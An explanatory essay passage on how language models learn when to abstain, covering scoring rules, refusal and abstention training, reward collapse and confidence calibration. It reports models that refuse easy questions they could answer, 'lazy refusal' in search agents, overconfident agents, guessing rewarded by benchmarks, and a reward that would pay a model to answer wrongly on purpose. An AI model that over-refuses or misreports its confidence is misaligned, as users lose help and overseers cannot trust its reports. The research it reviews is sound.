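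Practice cases and simulators let trainees make mistakes and see what follows. A trainee who misreads a practice scan harms no patient and can see the correct answer afterwards, and the scan looks the same as one in a real clinic. A skid track resembles the real task less closely, because the driver expects the skid and there is no oncoming traffic. Drivers can therefore wrongly apply to the road what they correctly learned about the track. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* recommends computer-generated hazards to show drivers the difference between their perceived and real skill. Such hazards could surprise drivers, unlike a planned exercise on a track.

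Ossmy and colleagues point out that mistakes with minor consequences become rarer after infancy. An adult learning to ski has farther to fall, and an adult learning a language may feel foolish. Telling learners that errors are welcome can reduce the embarrassment but not the injuries. On a real road, an instructor with a second brake pedal can stop a learner who approaches a bend too fast, but can't do much once the car has started to slide.

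## Language models trained to hold back

Developers can let a language model fail millions of times in training at little cost beyond computing. The model answers questions whose answers they already know, a program marks its responses, and wrong answers hurt nobody. Because developers can make the model attempt every question, caution need not limit what it learns about its own limits. Whether it does in practice depends on how they teach the model to hold back.

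Developers can train a language model to imitate examples in which the right reply is a refusal. They can also use reinforcement learning and score a wrong answer below "I don't know". Alternatively, they can make the model answer every question and state its confidence, and reward it when that confidence matches its accuracy.

Models had some self-knowledge before these methods became common. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues found that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the chance that its answer was correct, and that larger models did this better.

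### When a guess pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and takes away c points for a wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p expects to score

p − c(1 − p)

by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c at 3, answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds 75 per cent. With c at 1 the threshold is 50 per cent, and with c at 9 it is 90 per cent. With c at zero, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

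*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of language models set c at zero. Of the ten popular tests it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who use these scores to choose between models will favour the ones that guess.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose stating the scoring rule in the question. They tried this on 4,326 factual questions with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stakes rose. But at the equivalent of c = 3 and c = 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining everything. At c = 3, a negative score means fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model chose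 to give were right. A model can score this low because it overestimates its chances of being right or because it ignores the scoring rule, and the score alone doesn't show which.

The researchers also had each model write two answers and decline to answer if the two disagreed. At c = 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. On the ordinary version of the test, the same precaution looked like a loss of ability because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent.

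### What ordinary training does to confidence

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on questions that have no definite answer. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram but the dog's weight isn't given. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention on such questions by 24 per cent on average, and larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. However, nobody could answer these questions, so a model can detect the missing weight without having learned its own limits.

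A more direct test of self-knowledge comes from Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*. They trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same mixture of maths problems. Before a copy began to reason, they measured how strongly it favoured particular first words, and used this as a sign of its confidence. They then calculated the chance that a problem it went on to solve had a higher confidence score than one it failed. Random guessing would give 0.5:

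| Training | Score before reasoning |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 |
| Imitating a stronger model's correct solutions | 0.526 |
| Reward for right final answers | 0.320 |
| Word-by-word correction of its own attempts by a stronger model | 0.644 |

Before attempting a problem, the copy that learned from pass/fail rewards tended to be more confident about the ones it would fail. After it had written its solutions, though, its confidence was more useful than any other copy's. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident tenth raised its accuracy from 57.4 to 62.8 per cent. The training had made its confidence worse before an attempt and better afterwards, which would be little help to a robot that has to decide whether to lift a crate before it acts. The copy whose confidence best predicted success in advance had received much more detailed feedback on its attempts,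 though this is a single comparison on one model.

### Learning from examples of refusal

To teach refusal by example, developers collect questions that a model gets wrong, replace its answers with refusals, and mix in questions it gets right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests how far this training generalises. Sometimes a model knows little about a subject and makes up an answer. At other times it knows the subject but follows a misleading association, as a person might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. After training on 1,000 made-up answers replaced with refusals and 1,000 correct answers, a Llama model refused 82 per cent of new questions that led to made-up answers, but only 28 per cent of those that led to misleading associations. It had apparently learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects. Unfamiliarity was a poor guide to its limits, as it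 is for the robot that asks its mentor about every unfamiliar crate.

Trained refusal can also depend on the wording of a prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

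*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) examines whether a model trained in this way learns about itself at all. Moon estimated the chance that OLMo 3, a small open model, would answer each training question correctly, then trained it to answer only when that chance exceeded a threshold stated in the prompt, either 50 or 90 per cent. When tested on new questions with a threshold of 50 per cent, the trained model answered 31 per cent of them. It should have answered at least as many when the threshold was lowered to 30 per cent, but it answered only 17 per cent. At 75 per cent it answered 1 per cent, but this rose to more than 93 per cent when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words."

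As a control, Moon trained another copy of OLMo 3 on a different model's successes and failures. If OLMo 3 had learned its own limits, it should have chosen which questions to answer better than this control did, but it didn't. Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are hard in general. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did choose slightly better when it learned from its own results, though Moon ran that test only once. When the prompt told OLMo 3 never to abstain, it was at least as accurate as before the training, so the training had not made it less knowledgeable.

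### Rewarding abstention

A model that learns from rewards could in principle learn when to stop guessing. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show how this can go wrong in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, giving it 1 point for a right answer, a penalty for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points on average. The best policy was to answer the easy questions and decline the hard ones.

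Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering easy questions too. In all three runs, its median chance of answering 500 easy questions that it hadn't trained on fell from 100 per cent to 0.8 per cent or less, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002 per cent. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94 to 97 per cent of these questions right. In a control, they removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 100 per cent, so the penalties on hard questions had taught the model to decline easy ones.

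The model could not easily recover because abstaining always earned zero, whether or not it knew the answer. With a 0.002 per cent chance of answering, it attempted an easy question about once in 50,000 tries, so it almost never earned the point that would encourage it to answer again. Its caution had made the feedback one-sided, even though the developers knew all the answers. Developers usually add a penalty that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues proved that this pull fades along with the reward signal. The average reward also rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer watching only that number would see what looked like steady improvement.

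In a single run, the larger Qwen2.5-7B also stopped answering within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps before it recovered, and even then it answered only 65 per cent of the easy questions on average.

Training can also change the confidence threshold the developers intended. A common method samples a group of replies to each question and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If 16 of 17 replies abstain and one answers, the rescaled reward for the answer is about +4 if it is right and −4 if it is wrong, whatever the original penalty, so the training acts as if the penalty were 1. A penalty of 4.5 should teach the model to answer only when its confidence is above 82 per cent, but this method encourages it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent.

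Collapse requires a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points, so it isn't inevitable. Che and colleagues built their mixture to meet that condition. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that a model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) became both more accurate and better at abstaining during reward training, while its refusals of questions it should have answered rose only modestly.

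Developers can also make unnecessary refusal less rewarding. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a bias towards "lazy refusal" in agents that search for information over several steps, which arises because refusing takes less work than searching. Its remedy is to lower the reward for refusing a question as the model's chance of answering it correctly rises. If the model refuses too often overall, the reward can fall as low as −1.

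### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model answer every question and state its confidence q, a number from 0 to 1. The reward was

y − (q − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model's true chance of being right is p, its expected reward works out as

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when q equals p, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being correct. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7 and 0.40 when it claims to be certain. The first term grows with p, so answering more accurately also raises the expected reward.

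Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the paragraphs needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, calibration error |
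|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and accurate confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The confidence reward almost eliminated the error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On the other tests it roughly halved the error, while the ordinary reward raised it above the original model's. The model also became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But it stated its confidence after reasoning and answering, so these results don't show that it could predict its success before attempting a question.

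Rewarding only accurate confidence would give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states a confidence of 0.3, but it could lose nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero. Che and colleagues therefore give correct answers more weight than accurate confidence.

They used such a reward on the same mixture of questions that had led their model to stop answering. This time the small model had to answer every question, and a simple predictor estimated its chance of success from its internal state after it had read the question. The share of questions above the confidence threshold rose from 47 per cent to about 80, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. In a single run with the larger model, the figures were 98 and 94 per cent. The developers apply the threshold only after training, so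 they can make the model as cautious as they like without cutting off its feedback.

### Unable to answer, or taught not to

When a model declines a question, it may not know the answer, or its training or prompt may have made it reluctant to give one. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) describes a simple way to find out, which is to let the model decline at first, then ask the declined questions again and require an answer.

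Moon made a similar comparison using 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. When he added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the stakes by moving the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at the 50 per cent threshold, although it got about a third of them right when it had to answer.

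The models had more useful information about themselves than their refusals suggested. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, and used known results to convert its response into a probability that the answer was right. If the models had given only the answers with a probability above 50 per cent, they would have answered 46 per cent of questions, with 71 per cent accuracy. With the "I abstain" line, they answered 7 per cent, with 82 per cent accuracy. The conversion doesn't always transfer to other questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about more obscure subjects, at a threshold of 75 per cent, it did worse than the "I abstain" line.

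A model's actions can also differ from its beliefs in the opposite way. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often have internal signs that a problem can't be solved but answer it anyway.

Developers also teach models to refuse dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon, whether or not they know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that teaching models safety refusals first and "I don't know" second substantially reduced the number of questions they answered correctly, while the reverse order did not. Requiring the models to answer the questions they declined would help show whether they had lost knowledge or only become reluctant to use it.

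Asking a model in advance may not reveal its limits either. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, found that models were generally poor at predicting things about their own responses, such as whether they would find a question difficult or refuse to answer it. Larger models were not consistently better.

### Predicting success on real tasks

Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

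In their contract experiment, each model received nine offers in a row and could solve about half of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. But its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Experience of failure made Sonnet much more cautious but improved its self-knowledge only slightly. To find out whether declining work held back its learning, researchers could show a second group of models the outcomes of the contracts they declined, as Fazio and colleagues did with rejected beans.

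Working on a task doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. In a third experiment, models repaired real software over many steps, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that Gemini agents were also overconfident after finishing their work, predicting a 77 per cent success rate when the real rate was 22 per cent. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work tended to give the most accurate estimates.

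### When the limit keeps moving

A fixed estimate of a model's ability can quickly become outdated. In November 2026 the evaluator METR measured the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and reported that the length models can complete with 50% success was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a model that relied on an accurate description of its predecessor from a year earlier would put its limit at about a tenth of the true length.

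Trained refusals could go out of date. Suppose developers teach a model to decline the tasks it currently fails, then improve its skills or give it better tools. If it keeps declining those tasks, it gets no evidence that it can now do them, like the controller whose motor changed while it was barely pushing. The developers can avoid this by making the model attempt the tasks again and replacing the old training examples. A reward based on the model's current success rate, as in *To Answer or to Abstain*, can also adjust as the model improves.

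The models that Barkan and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overestimated their abilities. If models' beliefs generally lagged behind their growing abilities, they should underestimate themselves instead. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, which could happen if their ability rose while their estimate of it stayed the same. But they were also better at telling which tasks they could do, so at least part of the change looks like real self-knowledge. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

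Damani and colleagues suggest that their confidence training may generalise well partly because a model's stated confidence has to keep adjusting as the model improves. They didn't test that explanation separately. Researchers could test it by repeating the test suggested for the warehouse robot at regular intervals during training, with the model predicting its results before attempting the tasks. If its predictions matched its results from an earlier test better than its current results, its beliefs would be lagging behind its abilities.
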